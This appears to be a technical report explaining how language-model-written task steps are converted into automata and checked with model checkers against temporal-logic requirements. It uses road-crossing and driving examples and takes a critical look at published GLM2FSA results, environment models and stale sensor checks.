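# Checking and fine-tuning language-model-generated task automata with model-checker feedback

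## Automata, environment models and temporal requirements

A large language model can write instructions for almost any everyday task. Since 2022 researchers have been turning such instructions into finite-state automata, which are finite sets of states with conditional transitions between them that a machine can follow step by step. A program called a model checker can decide whether an automaton meets a formally stated requirement, whereas nobody can prove a paragraph of advice right or wrong. If the automaton does not meet the requirement, the model checker returns a run that violates it. Researchers have passed such results back to the language model as prompts or training data.

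The checking methods are much older than language models and were developed for programs whose parts run at the same time. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, observed that such programs have so many possible execution orders that exhaustive testing is impossible. In the same year, Amir Pnueli proposed temporal logic as a language for stating what programs must do. Model checking followed in 1981, in papers written independently in the USA and France. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009), who wrote those papers, look back on the field in their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking*. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 recent studies and still count temporal logic and model checking among the field's foundations. They also find that writing the formal requirements is the bottleneck.

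*Automaton-Based Representations of Task Knowledge from Generative Language Models* (Yang, Gaglione and colleagues, 2022) combined the two halves, and its first demonstration was crossing a road. A simplified version, with a pedestrian at a traffic light, is enough to introduce every part.

### Propositions and controllers

A proposition is a statement that is true or false at each moment. The pedestrian needs one about her surroundings, *green* ("the pedestrian light is green"), and two about her own actions, *look* and *cross*. The description omits everything else about the street. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) gives the usual way to connect propositions to the physical world, a labelling function that assigns to each physical state the set of propositions that hold in it. A stretch of behaviour then becomes a sequence of these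 sets.

A controller is a task automaton that reads conditions in the world and outputs actions. Formally it is a tuple ⟨Σ, A, Q, q₀, δ⟩. Each input in Σ is a set of propositions true at one moment, A holds the outputs (including "do nothing"), Q is the finite set of states, q₀ is the starting state, and δ fixes which transitions exist. Suppose a language model writes three steps: wait for the light to turn green, look both ways, cross. A natural reading gives this controller:

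- *Waiting* (the start): if *green* is false, do nothing and stay; if *green* is true, look and go to *Looked*.
- *Looked*: cross and go to *Across*, whatever the light shows.
- *Across*: do nothing and stay.

Yang and colleagues' GLM2FSA algorithm builds such controllers from text automatically. The definition allows several transitions for the same input, and the controller may then take any of them, though the pedestrian never has that choice.

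### The environment model and the product

The pedestrian does not operate the light, so the controller alone does not determine what happens in the street. An environment model describes how the light can behave. It is a transition system, which consists of a set of states, each labeled with the propositions true in it, and the possible transitions between them. Two states are enough here, *Red* (where *green* is false) and *Green* (where it is true). The light can stay the same or change at every step, which gives four transitions. The model does not include timing or probabilities.

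*Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2023) describes a general method for building an environment model. The method creates one state for every combination of propositions (2ⁿ states for n propositions), adds each transition that the real system allows, and deletes the states left without any transitions. For a three-coloured traffic light, this reduces eight states to three. The paper's example also shows how easily an environment model can go wrong. It gives the order of the lights as red, green, yellow, red, but lists the transitions as green to red, red to yellow and yellow to green, which is the same cycle in reverse. A model checker would accept either version. The paper also mentions a more cautious alternative, which is to allow transitions between every pair of states. This misses no transitions, but checking takes more computation.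 The two-state light above uses this alternative.

The product automaton combines controller and environment model into one system, and its runs are the ones that the model checker examines. Each of its states is a pair (p, q), with p from the environment model and q from the controller. In one step the controller reads the label of p, outputs an action a and moves to q′, while the environment moves to some p′. In symbols, with λ(p) for the label of p and δ_M for the environment's transitions, the successors of (p, q) are

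{(p′, q′) : δ(q, λ(p), a, q′) = 1 for some action a, and δ_M(p, p′) = 1}.

The step carries as its own label everything true during it, namely λ(p) together with a. Two light states and three controller states give six pairs:

| Product state | True during the step | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| (Red, Waiting) | nothing | (Red, Waiting), (Green, Waiting) |
| (Green, Waiting) | *green*, *look* | (Red, Looked), (Green, Looked) |
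| (Red, Looked) | *cross* | (Red, Across), (Green, Across) |
| (Green, Looked) | *green*, *cross* | (Red, Across), (Green, Across) |
| (Red, Across) | nothing | (Red, Across), (Green, Across) |
| (Green, Across) | *green* | (Red, Across), (Green, Across) |

A run starts in either of the top two rows and follows the last column forever. In this version, the pedestrian's actions do not affect the light. In the 2022 definition, the environment model also takes the controller's actions as input and can respond to them, for instance by moving to a state where a special proposition, *goal*, is true.

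### Requirements in linear temporal logic

A requirement is a formal statement that every run must satisfy. Requirements are usually written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds four temporal operators to "and", "or" and "not". An LTL formula is true or false at a given moment in an infinite run.

| Operator | Letter in checking tools | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| □φ | G | φ holds now and at every later moment |
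| ◇φ | F | φ holds now or at some later moment |
| ○φ | X | φ holds at the next moment |
| φ U ψ | U | ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every moment before that |

Two of the four are conveniences. ◇φ abbreviates "true U φ", and □φ abbreviates ¬◇¬φ.

The formula □(*cross* → *green*) means that the pedestrian never crosses on red. This is a safety requirement, meaning that something bad must never happen. ◇*cross* means that she eventually crosses, which is a liveness requirement because something good must eventually happen. The distinction is Lamport's, and Alpern and Schneider (1985) made it exact in *Defining Liveness*. A run that breaks a safety requirement does so at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens afterwards can change that. Tripakis (2019), in *Safety and Liveness*, calls the run up to that point a bad prefix. A liveness requirement can still be met after any finite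 part of a run. Some requirements combine safety and liveness. For example, (¬*cross*) U *green* means that the pedestrian does not cross before the first green light, which is safety, and that a green light does come, which is liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

Designers need both kinds of requirement. A pedestrian who never leaves the kerb never crosses on red, and the newsletter Computer Things makes the general point that a system that does nothing satisfies all safety properties. Of the fifteen driving rules that Yang and colleagues used in 2023, nine are pure safety requirements, such as □(¬*green traffic light* → ¬*go straight*), and six contain an "eventually", such as □(*stop sign* → ◇*stop*). "Eventually" sets no deadline, so a car that drives through the stop sign and halts a kilometre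 later satisfies the second formula.

### Two kinds of counterexample

A counterexample is a run, returned by the model checker, that breaks the requirement. The pedestrian's controller fails □(*cross* → *green*), as two consecutive states in the table show: (Green, Waiting), (Red, Looked). She sees green and looks both ways, but the light turns red while she is looking, and she steps out. These two steps break the requirement regardless of what follows. The instructions that Yang and colleagues got from GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, had the same gap, and they remark that a human could easily miss it too.

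One repair is to have her do nothing and return to *Waiting* if the light is red in *Looked*. She then crosses only on green, so the safety requirement holds, but ◇*cross* fails because the model allows the light to stay red forever. The counterexample is (Red, Waiting) repeated without end. No finite run could show this failure, since a green step might still follow any number of red ones. The model checker can still print the counterexample, because a system with finitely many states that fails an LTL requirement always has a failing run made up of a finite opening followed by a loop. A University of Cambridge lecture reproduces such a printout from the model checker NuSMV, for the false claim that whenever there is no request, there will eventually be one. The line "Loop starts here" appears above a state in which no request is made.

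The controller is not at fault if the light stays red, so the requirement should begin with an assumption, as in □◇*green* → ◇*cross*, or "if the light keeps turning green, the pedestrian eventually crosses". The road-crossing requirement in the 2022 paper has this form, with the absence of cars added to the assumption. NuSMV offers fairness constraints for the same purpose. Cavada, Cimatti and colleagues explain in *NuSMV 2.7 Tutorial* that these restrict the check to runs along which a given formula is true infinitely often.

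The repaired controller still fails. The new counterexample alternates between (Green, Waiting) and (Red, Looked). The light turns red each time the pedestrian looks and green each time she goes back to waiting. A better repair keeps her in *Looked*, doing nothing, until the light is green, and this controller passes both requirements. The loop in the counterexample may exist only because the environment model doesn't specify how long green lasts, since a real light wouldn't change in step with a pedestrian's glances. The counterexample proves that the controller violates the requirement in this environment model, and a person or another program has to work out which of the three to change.

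### What a model checker does

A model checker decides whether every run of a finite system satisfies a requirement. Cimatti, Clarke and colleagues, in *NUSMV*, contrast this with testing and simulation, which cover only a limited part of the possible behaviour of a complex system. The product automaton above has infinitely many runs but only six states. To check safety, the model checker starts with the two *Waiting* pairs and keeps adding successors. The first round adds the *Looked* pairs, the second adds the *Across* pairs, and the third adds nothing, so the search ends. If none of the steps found is bad, no run contains a bad step. To check liveness, the model checker looks for a reachable loop on which the good thing never happens. Both searches always end because the system has finitely many states.

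Testing could easily miss the original fault. If the light changed while the agent was looking in 1% of real crossings, ten trial crossings would miss the fault about nine times in ten, and a hundred would still miss it more than a third of the time. NuSMV can also generate random runs, but Cavada and colleagues present this as a way to get familiar with a model before verifying it.

Exhaustive search becomes harder as systems grow, because each added true-or-false proposition can double the number of states. Cimatti and colleagues therefore store sets of states as compact Boolean formulas, a technique that has made it possible to verify systems with more than 10²⁰ states. This capacity is more than enough for controllers with a handful of steps.

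An automaton can pass the check and still fail at its task. If the language model had written "if the light is green, cross" for the last step, and the program building the automaton had added no transition for red, the pair (Red, Looked) would have no successor. Cavada and colleagues warn that such a deadlock can make some requirements vacuously true. Here, the requirement that the pedestrian crosses if the light keeps turning green would pass, because the logic applies only to infinite runs, which excludes the run in which she gets stuck. Yang and colleagues also state in their 2023 paper that the guarantee carries over to the real system only if the environment model captures every transition the system allows.

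### Three jobs for an automaton

The pedestrian's automaton chooses actions, but automata have two other uses in this literature. One is as a reward machine, which takes events as input and gives rewards to a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error. For the crossing, it might give a reward of 1 the first time the pedestrian crosses on green and 0 at every other step, so she has to learn which actions lead to the reward.

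Automata can also state requirements. An automaton with the states *Fine* and *Broken*, which moves permanently from *Fine* to *Broken* when *cross* is true and *green* is false, expresses □(*cross* → *green*). A run satisfies this requirement if the automaton stays in *Fine*. Büchi automata accept or reject infinite runs, and Alpern and Schneider (1986) showed in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* how to tell from such an automaton's structure whether the property it specifies is safety or liveness. Every LTL formula has an equivalent Büchi automaton, though some Büchi automata have no equivalent LTL formula.

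These automata can look alike on paper, but errors in them have quite different consequences. A wrong transition in a controller makes the pedestrian take the wrong action, and one in a reward machine teaches her the wrong behavior. A wrong transition in a requirement makes the verdict on every controller checked against it unreliable, and the model checker may never produce a counterexample.

In the method this report covers, a language model generates the steps of a task, a program builds an automaton from them, and a model checker checks the automaton, combined with an environment model, against the requirements. The result then goes back to the language model, either as a prompt that describes the failure or as training data that ranks one answer above another. *CaMeLoT* (2026) is a recent example of the prompting version. It translates a language model's plan into a finite-state machine,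 checks it with NuSMV's successor nuXmv, restates any counterexample in ordinary words and prompts the model to repair the plan. Control engineers can also compute a controller directly from an LTL formula, as *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* notes.

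## How a language model's text becomes an automaton that can be checked

A controller computed from an LTL formula is only as complete as the formula. Yang and colleagues write requirements for a few critical safety rules and leave out most of the task, so they cannot compute a controller from those requirements. Their GLM2FSA algorithm, first posted in 2022 and published in 2025, instead builds the controller from a language model's description of the task. They use the requirements to check the result. The language model writes only prose, which fixed rules turn into states and transitions.

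### From a prompt to verb phrases

The first prompt is "Steps for:" followed by the task, with "[1]" on a new line. A language model will normally continue this text with a numbered list. If the steps are too coarse, the user can request substeps for each one and decide how many layers to request. Yang and colleagues also use a setting that makes the language model more likely to write certain keywords, such as *if* and *wait*, because the algorithm has no rules for their synonyms.

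The algorithm parses each step with spaCy, an open-source language-processing library. It labels every word with its part of speech and joins each verb and its noun into a verb phrase. It also reduces words to their base forms, so "cars are coming" and "a car comes" both become *car come*. It converts the words "and", "or" and "not" into logical operators. In the 2022 version, Yang and colleagues treat every verb phrase as an action unless the rule for a keyword makes it a condition. In "cross the road if no cars are coming", *cross road* is an action and *car come* is a negated condition.

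### A rule for each keyword

Each step becomes one state, and the last step leads to a final state where nothing more happens. The keywords determine the transitions. In the table, A stands for an action and C for a condition.

| Wording of the step | If C is true | If C is false |
|---|---|---|
| A (no keyword) | do A, go to the next step | the same |
| go to step j | do nothing, go to step j | the same |
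| if C, A | do A, go to the next step | do nothing, stay |
| if C, A₁; if not C, A₂ | do A₁, follow the first branch | do A₂, follow the second branch |
| wait for C, then A; or A after C | do A, go to the next step | do nothing, stay |
| A until C | do nothing, go to the next step | do A, stay |

A plain "if" means something different in GLM2FSA than in ordinary English. A person who reads "if it is raining, open your umbrella" on a dry day skips the step, but a GLM2FSA controller stays in its current state until it rains. "If" and "wait" therefore produce the same transitions, and an optional step can block the whole task.

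The 2025 version moves "until" into the row for "wait" and takes the first phrase as the condition. Taken literally, this rule would make *stay* the condition and *cars pass* the action in "stay until the cars pass". The rule is probably a misprint, since the appendix still describes a controller that stays in its state until the condition becomes true.

### An automaton from four steps

In 2022 Yang and colleagues asked GPT-3 how to cross the road at a traffic light and got four steps. The rules give this controller:

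| State | Step | Transitions |
|---|---|---|
| q₁ | Locate the traffic light | always: *locate traffic light*, go to q₂ |
| q₂ | Wait for the light to turn green | *green*: do nothing, go to q₃; not *green*: do nothing, stay |
| q₃ | Look both ways before crossing | always: *look both ways*, go to q₄ |
| q₄ | Cross if no cars are coming | not *car come*: *cross road*, go to q₅; *car come*: do nothing, stay |
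| q₅ | (end) | always: do nothing, stay |

The third step contains two verb phrases, *look both ways* and *cross road*, joined by "before", for which there is no rule. The rule for steps without a keyword outputs all the verb phrases in the step, so the pedestrian would start crossing while she looks. The table leaves out *cross road*, as a human reader would, and so does the NuSMV code that Yang and colleagues print for this task. Their published rules do not explain how the algorithm excludes it.

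The rules carry over the gap already noted in GPT-3's text: in q₄ the controller checks for cars but no longer checks the light.

### Matching the vocabulary

A requirement about *cross road* does not constrain a controller whose action is called *walk across road*. The 2022 version of GLM2FSA therefore asks the language model whether the phrases in each pair "lead to the same effect". If the answer is yes, the algorithm replaces one phrase with the other everywhere. Twenty phrases require 190 questions. In one example, Yang and colleagues compared GPT-3's steps for restarting a modem and router with a model based on instructions from Spectrum, an internet provider. GPT-3 answered yes for all four pairs, one of which was "Disconnect the router's power source" and "Turn off the router".

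Suppose the language model wrongly classifies *cross road* and *walk across road* as different. The requirement □(*cross road* → *green*) then holds vacuously for a pedestrian who walks across on red, because her controller never outputs *cross road*. The requirement ◇*cross road* fails for the same reason, even though she reaches the other side. Yang and colleagues warn only about such unexpected failures, which are less dangerous than vacuous passes because somebody will investigate them.

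Verification can also miss a failure if the language model wrongly treats two phrases as equivalent. GPT-3's steps mention "the traffic light", which could be the light for cars. If the language model equates it with the pedestrian light in the requirement, a controller that sends the pedestrian out while the cars have a green light will pass verification.

The later versions give the language model a fixed list of propositions and actions and ask it to rewrite its own steps in these terms. This takes far fewer questions, but it can change the meaning of a step. In the 2025 paper, GPT-4's instructions for turning right at a stop sign end with straightening the steering wheel. GPT-4 rewrites this step as "Go straight", the closest action on the list. One requirement forbids going straight while a pedestrian is in view, so the controller now violates it by straightening the wheel if a pedestrian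 appears towards the end of the turn.

In the 2023 paper on fine-tuning, the rewriting may even have caused the failure that the model checker found. The task was to turn right at a traffic light, and Llama 2's last step was to turn right "if it is safe". The rewritten step requires only that there is no pedestrian on the right. NuSMV then returned a run in which the controller finds no car on the left, checks for pedestrians and turns right just as a car arrives from the left. The original step excluded this, because it is not safe to turn in front of a car. The controller would have met the requirement if the rewritten step had also required no car from the left. Yang and colleagues present the failure as an edge case that human inspection could hardly catch. They do acknowledge that rewriting can introduce mistakes, and one aim of their fine-tuning is to produce steps that are easier to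 rewrite correctly.

### Asking for preconditions

*Multimodal Pretrained Models for Verifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (Yang, Neary and Topcu, 2024) keeps GLM2FSA's parsing but gets more information from the language model. Its algorithm, LLM2Automata, prompts GPT-4 to define each action in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation for planning problems. A PDDL action has a precondition, which must hold before the action, and an effect, which holds after it.

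GPT-4's steps for the road-crossing task are to approach the crossing, wait for green and cross. The last step has no keyword, so under GLM2FSA the pedestrian would cross whatever the light shows. In LLM2Automata, a step without a keyword waits for its precondition. GPT-4 gave *cross road* the precondition that the light is green and the pedestrian is at the crossing, so the pedestrian crosses only on green. The precondition does not require the road to be clear of cars, so this controller may still send the pedestrian in front of a car that runs the light.

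Preconditions can also block a task. GPT-4 generated a precondition that a pedestrian can approach the crossing only if she is not already there. Applied literally, this rule keeps the automaton in its first state forever if the pedestrian starts at the crossing.

In GLM2FSA and LLM2Automata, the robot runs the same automaton that is checked, choosing transitions according to what it observes. LLM2Automata has a companion method, Automata2Env, which uses camera images to determine which propositions are true. Automata2Env also adds transitions for images that are hard to classify, and Yang and colleagues include these transitions when they check the controller.

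### Converting a program

Many robots run programs rather than automata. In *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning*, Yang, Ward and colleagues (2024) ask a language model to write the program, which an algorithm called Exe2FSA then converts into an automaton. The program can call functions that return true or false, for example to indicate whether the robot sees a pedestrian, and functions that carry out actions, such as stopping. Each function corresponds to a proposition.

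Exe2FSA first parses the program into an abstract syntax tree, which shows how its statements are nested. It then goes through the tree, builds a small automaton for each statement using built-in rules for the programming language's keywords, and connects these automata. It cannot handle structures it has no rule for.

Because the robot runs the program, the automaton has to cover everything the program can do. Let F(f) be the proposition for a function call f, 𝒜 the automaton and TS the environment model. Every sequence of calls f₁f₂… that the program can make must then satisfy

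F(f₁)F(f₂)… ∈ Traces(𝒜 ⊗ TS),

where the right-hand side contains all label sequences of the product automaton. If this condition holds, any safety requirement that the product automaton satisfies also holds for the program. Extra runs in the automaton can cause false alarms but cannot hide a violation.

Yang and colleagues state this condition as a property of Exe2FSA but do not prove that the algorithm has it. Their proof covers only the safety of several verified plans joined together. The printed algorithm also leaves some doubt, because after adding the automaton for one statement, it continues from that automaton's first state instead of its last. Whether a run can complete one statement and go on to the next therefore depends on the built-in rules.

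The automata in their driving example also omit variable assignments, which they consider irrelevant to the requirement. That is reasonable if a variable holds a speed. But a program could store the result of a pedestrian check, stop for a while, and then drive off based on the stored result. An automaton that omits the assignment and checks for pedestrians again when the robot drives off would pass the model checker, even though the real robot could drive at a pedestrian who had arrived since the stored check.

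Rule-based conversion remains in use. *RepV* (2025) uses a predefined grammar to convert plans written in either prose or code.

### Letting the language model write the model-checker code

The language model can also write the model checker's input directly. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 one worked example and asked them to translate plans into NuSMV code. The code has a true-or-false variable for each fact about an object, with initial values taken from the description. An action's preconditions become guards on updates to these variables, and its effects become the new values. Another variable, *stage*, takes the values s0, s1 and so on to keep the actions in order. The language model also writes the LTL requirement, typically that the goal eventually holds.

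This approach needs no keyword rules and can handle any wording, but it doesn't guarantee that the code describes the plan. Ramani and colleagues report that some of GPT-5's models passed the check without fully reflecting the plan's intent. Syntax errors are less of a worry because the model checker rejects files that contain them, whereas code that compiles but describes a different plan produces no such error. In *PAT-Agent* (2025), which has language models write code for a model checker called PAT, the strongest single language model's code failed to compile in 25% of cases.

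### The file that the model checker reads

Even if the robot follows the automaton directly, the automaton must be translated into code for NuSMV, and this last translation can also introduce errors. The NuSMV module that Yang and colleagues printed for crossing the road in 2022 differs from GPT-3's four steps. At a traffic light, the pedestrian looks both ways before considering the light. If it is green, she crosses without regard to cars. If it is red, the module moves to the state meant for roads without a traffic light, and she crosses on red once no car is coming. The requirement in the same file cannot expose either difference because it checks only that she eventually reaches her goal, assuming that no car comes while the light is green. In their 2025 appendix, Yang and colleagues present the controller code as the implementation for the stop-sign example, but it is a reprint of the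 road-crossing controllers.

The right-turn example of 2023 has larger discrepancies. These are the rewritten steps from before fine-tuning, next to the module in the appendix:

| | Steps | NuSMV module |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | none from the left | none from the right |
| Pedestrians | none on the right | no condition |
| Green light | go straight, then check for cars and pedestrians before turning | go straight or turn right at once; only straight if a car comes from the right |
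| Red light | matters only in the second step | always stop next |
| Order of steps | five steps in sequence | no variable for the current step |

The counterexample that Yang and colleagues report passes through numbered controller states. This module has no such states, so NuSMV cannot have produced the counterexample from it. The module does violate the same requirement, but for a different reason. It contains no check for cars from the left.

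After fine-tuning, the steps are to observe the light, check for a car on the left and a pedestrian on the right, and turn if there is neither. The module that Yang and colleagues print for this controller tests the correct two conditions, but uses their values at one moment to set the action for the next. The road can therefore be clear at the first moment, and a car can arrive from the left at the second, while the action is *turn right*. This run violates one of the two sample requirements printed below the module, and a run in which a pedestrian appears at the same point would violate the other. The automaton avoids this problem because it tests the conditions and acts in the same step, and Yang and colleagues report that it satisfies every requirement. Their 2022 module also gets the timing right.

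These modules may be simplified illustrations rather than the files used to produce the published results. The appendix does not explain how to turn an automaton into a module. A converter would make this step repeatable, and *As You Wish* (2026), a system for planning missions in agriculture, includes one. The language model writes the mission plan in XML, a structured text format, and the converter translates it into Promela, the input language of the model checker SPIN. A mistake in the converter could affect many plans, but engineers would have to find and correct it only once.

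## Checking the automaton in a model of its environment

The verdict depends on the environment model, even when the automaton and the model checker's file describe the plan correctly. The right turn at a traffic light in Yang and colleagues' 2023 paper on fine-tuning is a good example because the paper includes the steps, the controller, the environment model, the requirement and the counterexample.

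### A right turn from start to finish

After rewriting, Llama 2's instructions have five steps, from which GLM2FSA builds this controller:

| State | Condition | Output | Next state | If the condition is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ | none | *observe traffic light* | q₁ | |
| q₁ | *green traffic light* | *go straight* | q₂ | do nothing, stay |
| q₂ | none | *observe car from left* | q₃ | |
| q₃ | no *car from left* | *check pedestrian at right* | q₄ | do nothing, stay |
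| q₄ | no *pedestrian at right* | *turn right* | q₅ | do nothing, stay |
| q₅ | (end) | | | |

The three looking steps are ordinary outputs and don't affect the information the controller has. It reads the propositions afresh at every step, and its only memory is its current state. If it is in q₄, no car was coming from the left when it left q₃.

The environment model for this junction has five states, p₀ to p₄, whose labels describe the light, cars from the left, oncoming cars and pedestrians on either side. This model comes from people or system manuals, not from the language model. Combining its states with the controller's six gives thirty pairs, and the check starts from all five pairs that contain q₀.

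The requirement, as given in the appendix, is □(*car from left* ∨ *pedestrian at right* → ¬*turn right*). The main text omits the outer brackets and gives □¬*turn right* ∨ ¬(*car from left* ∨ *pedestrian at right*). Under the usual precedence rules, this means "the car never turns right, or the road is clear at the first moment", which nearly any controller would satisfy in a run that begins on an empty road.

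NuSMV found that the controller fails the requirement and returned the states (p₀, q₃), (p₄, q₄), (p₁, q₅). This is the end of a run, since the controller needs three steps to get from q₀ to q₃. Most of what happens in it follows from the controller's own transitions:

- (p₀, q₃): The controller moves on to q₄, so no car is coming from the left in p₀.
- (p₄, q₄): The controller turns right, so there is no pedestrian at the right in p₄. The requirement fails all the same, so a car must be coming from the left.
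- (p₁, q₅): The controller has finished. The requirement is already broken, and nothing in p₁ can change that.

The second pair breaks the requirement because the product automaton joins each action to the environment state in which the controller chose it. Yang and colleagues describe a car that comes from the left just after the agent has been "checking or waiting for pedestrians", and add that the light has turned back to red by then.

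While a pedestrian is at the right, the controller stays in q₄, possibly for many steps, without checking the left again. If the pedestrian takes ten seconds to cross, a car has plenty of time to arrive from the left. This is true even if a single step is too short for a car to appear, which is possible because the model has no clock and a step may last only a tenth of a second.

The same run also violates two other requirements on the list. One forbids any turn while a car is coming from the left, and the other forbids a right turn on red in front of such a car. If the training score is the number of satisfied requirements, a single fault therefore lowers the score by three points.

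The fine-tuned model's controller avoids this fault and reportedly satisfies all fifteen requirements, but that result is hard to reproduce from the printed automaton. The controller never outputs *stop*, so □(¬*green traffic light* → ◇*stop*) fails as soon as the light is red. If doing nothing counts as stopping, that requirement holds, but □(*green traffic light* → ◇¬*stop*) then fails because the controller does nothing forever after the turn, even when the light turns green again. The files used to produce the published result presumably resolve this in a way the paper doesn't describe.

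### What to put into the environment model

The driving requirements use ten propositions about the surroundings, so a complete environment model has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. If any state can follow any state, including itself, the model has 1,048,576 transitions. The printed model of the junction has five states.

Yang and colleagues see the computation needed to check the complete model as its drawback, but this is a weak reason to prune a model of this size. With the six-state controller, the complete model gives 6,144 pairs, far fewer than NuSMV can handle. The complete model is also the easiest to store as a formula, since a transition relation that allows everything is just "true". Computation starts to matter with many more propositions, or with a model checker that lists states one by one.

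A better reason to remove transitions from the model is to avoid false alarms. Suppose a controller finds no stop sign in one step and drives on in the next. In the complete model, a stop sign can appear between the two steps, so the controller fails a requirement never to drive past one without stopping. Real stop signs stay where they are, so a designer can delete the transitions in which a sign appears or disappears while the car is in the same place. This removes the counterexample and loses nothing, as long as the model still lets the car arrive at a new junction.

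It is harder to tell whether a deletion is harmless when it concerns how people behave. In the appendix, Yang and colleagues check a left turn at a light with a green arrow. The fine-tuned controller turns left in the same step that it reads the green arrow, and checks nothing else. They report that it meets all fifteen requirements, one of which forbids turning while a car is coming from the left. It meets this one only because the environment model for this junction contains no cars from the left. The model contains oncoming cars and pedestrians at the left, but only while the arrow is not green.

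So the controller passes because the model assumes that everyone else obeys the lights. That assumption may be reasonable for checking whether the controller follows the traffic rules, but it excludes the drivers who matter most when checking whether the controller will hit anyone. The same controller fails in the complete model, and the counterexample is a run in which a car comes from the left while the arrow is green.

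The NuSMV listings in the same appendix, by contrast, describe the surroundings with nine unconstrained true-or-false variables, which gives 512 states and all 262,144 possible transitions. Even if the listings matched the controllers exactly, their results could therefore differ from those obtained with the printed environment models. Yang and colleagues' 2024 paper on robot programs also allows every transition throughout, but this has almost no drawback there because the examples have only one or two propositions about the surroundings.

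### When a pass carries over to the real system

Yang and colleagues state the link between the check and the world as a theorem. Let M be the environment model, C the controller, S the real system and Φ the requirement. G(C, S) stands for what one records by operating the controller in the real system, as a sequence of propositions and actions. If M "captures complete information" from S, then

M ⊗ C ⊨ Φ ⟹ G(C, S) ⊨ Φ.

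A controller that passes the check also meets the requirement in operation. If some recording broke the requirement, that recording would be a counterexample, so the product automaton would fail the requirement too, which contradicts the assumption that it passed.

The proof works only if the recording is also a run of the product automaton. Everything thus depends on what "complete information" means, and a small example shows what goes wrong when a single transition is missing. Let the right-turn controller be in q₃ with no pedestrians about, and let the environment have two states, *Clear* and *Car*:

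| Change on the left | Happens in the street | Present in the model |
|---|---|---|
| *Clear* to *Clear* | yes | yes |
| *Car* to *Car* | yes | yes |
| *Car* to *Clear* | yes | yes |
| *Clear* to *Car* | yes | no |

In the model, the controller waits in q₃ while there is a car. Once it reads *Clear*, it moves to q₄, and the road is still clear because no transition leads back to *Car*. Every run satisfies the requirement, so the controller passes. On a real street, a car can arrive between the two steps, and the controller turns in front of it. The missing transition excludes exactly the runs in which the controller is wrong, and the model checker's output does not show this. Somebody could easily make this mistake by building the model from a few recordings in which waiting cars drove off and none arrived.

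The paper's definition allows such a model. It requires M to contain all transitions (σ, ¬σ) that the system allows, where σ is a single proposition. Read literally, this covers changes from true to false but not from false to true. The model in the table contains the change from *Car* to *Clear*, so it "captures complete information", and the theorem is false for it. Requiring the reverse changes as well would help but would not be enough, because a model could let the light turn red in one step and a car arrive in another, yet contain no step in which both happen together, as they do in the right-turn counterexample.

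The proof requires the stronger condition that every run of the real system, written as a sequence of propositions, is also a run of the model. A model with all 2ⁿ states and every transition always meets this condition, but for a pruned model someone has to argue that each deleted transition cannot happen in the real system.

Even then, the theorem as stated is too strong for requirements that contain "eventually". A recording is finite and may end before the required event happens. For example, if a recording ends while a car is still slowing down for a stop sign it has seen, the car has not yet satisfied □(*stop sign* → ◇*stop*), although the controller may pass the check and the car may stop a second later. Safety requirements do not have this problem, because a recording that violates one contains the whole violation.

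The check also assumes that every action succeeds, as Yang and colleagues note. A car that brakes on ice and slides through the junction still satisfies the stop-sign formula, because its controller output *stop*.

Yang and colleagues suggest using observed runs in place of the guarantee when the model is incomplete, and also using them to check whether it is complete. A single recorded change that the model lacks proves it incomplete, but no number of runs that fit the model can prove it complete, because the next run may not fit.

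For a real robot, the condition is probably never fully met. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (2019) assumes that any model of a robot's motion is approximate, and that engineers must also simplify the control software to keep verification manageable. It suggests monitoring the robot during operation. A monitor compares what happens with what the model allows, and the robot can switch to a simpler, trusted controller when the two differ. In the example above, the monitor would have very little time to react, because the controller turns in the same step as the car arrives, and the car's arrival is the first event that the model does not allow.

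Engineers can also repair the controller when the environment violates the model's assumptions. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Repair High-Level Robot Controllers from Assumption Violations* presents INPROVF, a framework in which a language model proposes repairs and formal methods verify them. It combines the two because repair by formal methods alone requires too much computation for large state spaces.

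### Checks that go out of date

The right-turn controller checks for cars from the left but relies on the result later, when it may no longer be true. The same mistake occurs in the other counterexamples that Yang and colleagues report, including two for programs that GPT-4o-mini or a similar generator wrote for real robots.

The first of these robots is a Jackal, a small wheeled vehicle for outdoor use. Yang and colleagues asked for a program that turns right at a 90-degree intersection. One answer stops the robot if there is a pedestrian, but its next line publishes a velocity, which makes the robot drive. The requirement is □(*pedestrian* → ○¬*publish velocity*), which means that whenever there is a pedestrian, the robot must not be driving at the next step.

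With one proposition about the surroundings, the environment model has two states and four transitions, and a violation takes three steps:

1. The robot sees a pedestrian.
2. It stops, and there is a pedestrian in front of it.
3. It drives.

Yang and colleagues describe this as another pedestrian arriving after the stop, and they point out that the robot does not look again before it drives. But the pedestrian in the run could also be the one who made the robot stop. The language model's second program passes model checking. It puts the check inside a loop, so the robot looks before every command and drives only if the way is clear.

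In the backpack task, an indoor robot has to fetch its user's backpack from the lounge. It cannot lift the backpack, so it must ask somebody to put it in its basket. The robot must ask only when both a person and the backpack are in the room, written □(¬(*person* ∧ *backpack*) → ¬*ask*). One program goes to the lounge and checks once that the backpack is there. It then looks for a person and asks, trying again after a second until somebody says yes. In the counterexample, the robot performs *ask* when the backpack is absent. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a case in which somebody takes the backpack and answers no, and the robot then asks the next person for a backpack that is gone. The logic is the same as in the right-turn example, though the consequences are milder.

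The fourth case is the left turn at the green arrow. Before fine-tuning, Llama 2's controller waits for the arrow, then for a gap in oncoming traffic, and then turns without checking any further condition. Yang and colleagues report that it fails the requirement that a car may turn left without a green arrow only if no car is coming from any side. They print no counterexample, but one is easy to construct. The arrow is green at the first wait and the road is clear at the second, but the arrow goes out and an oncoming car appears as the controller turns.

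| Task | What the controller or program read | What it then does | What may have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right turn | no car from the left | turns right | a car has arrived |
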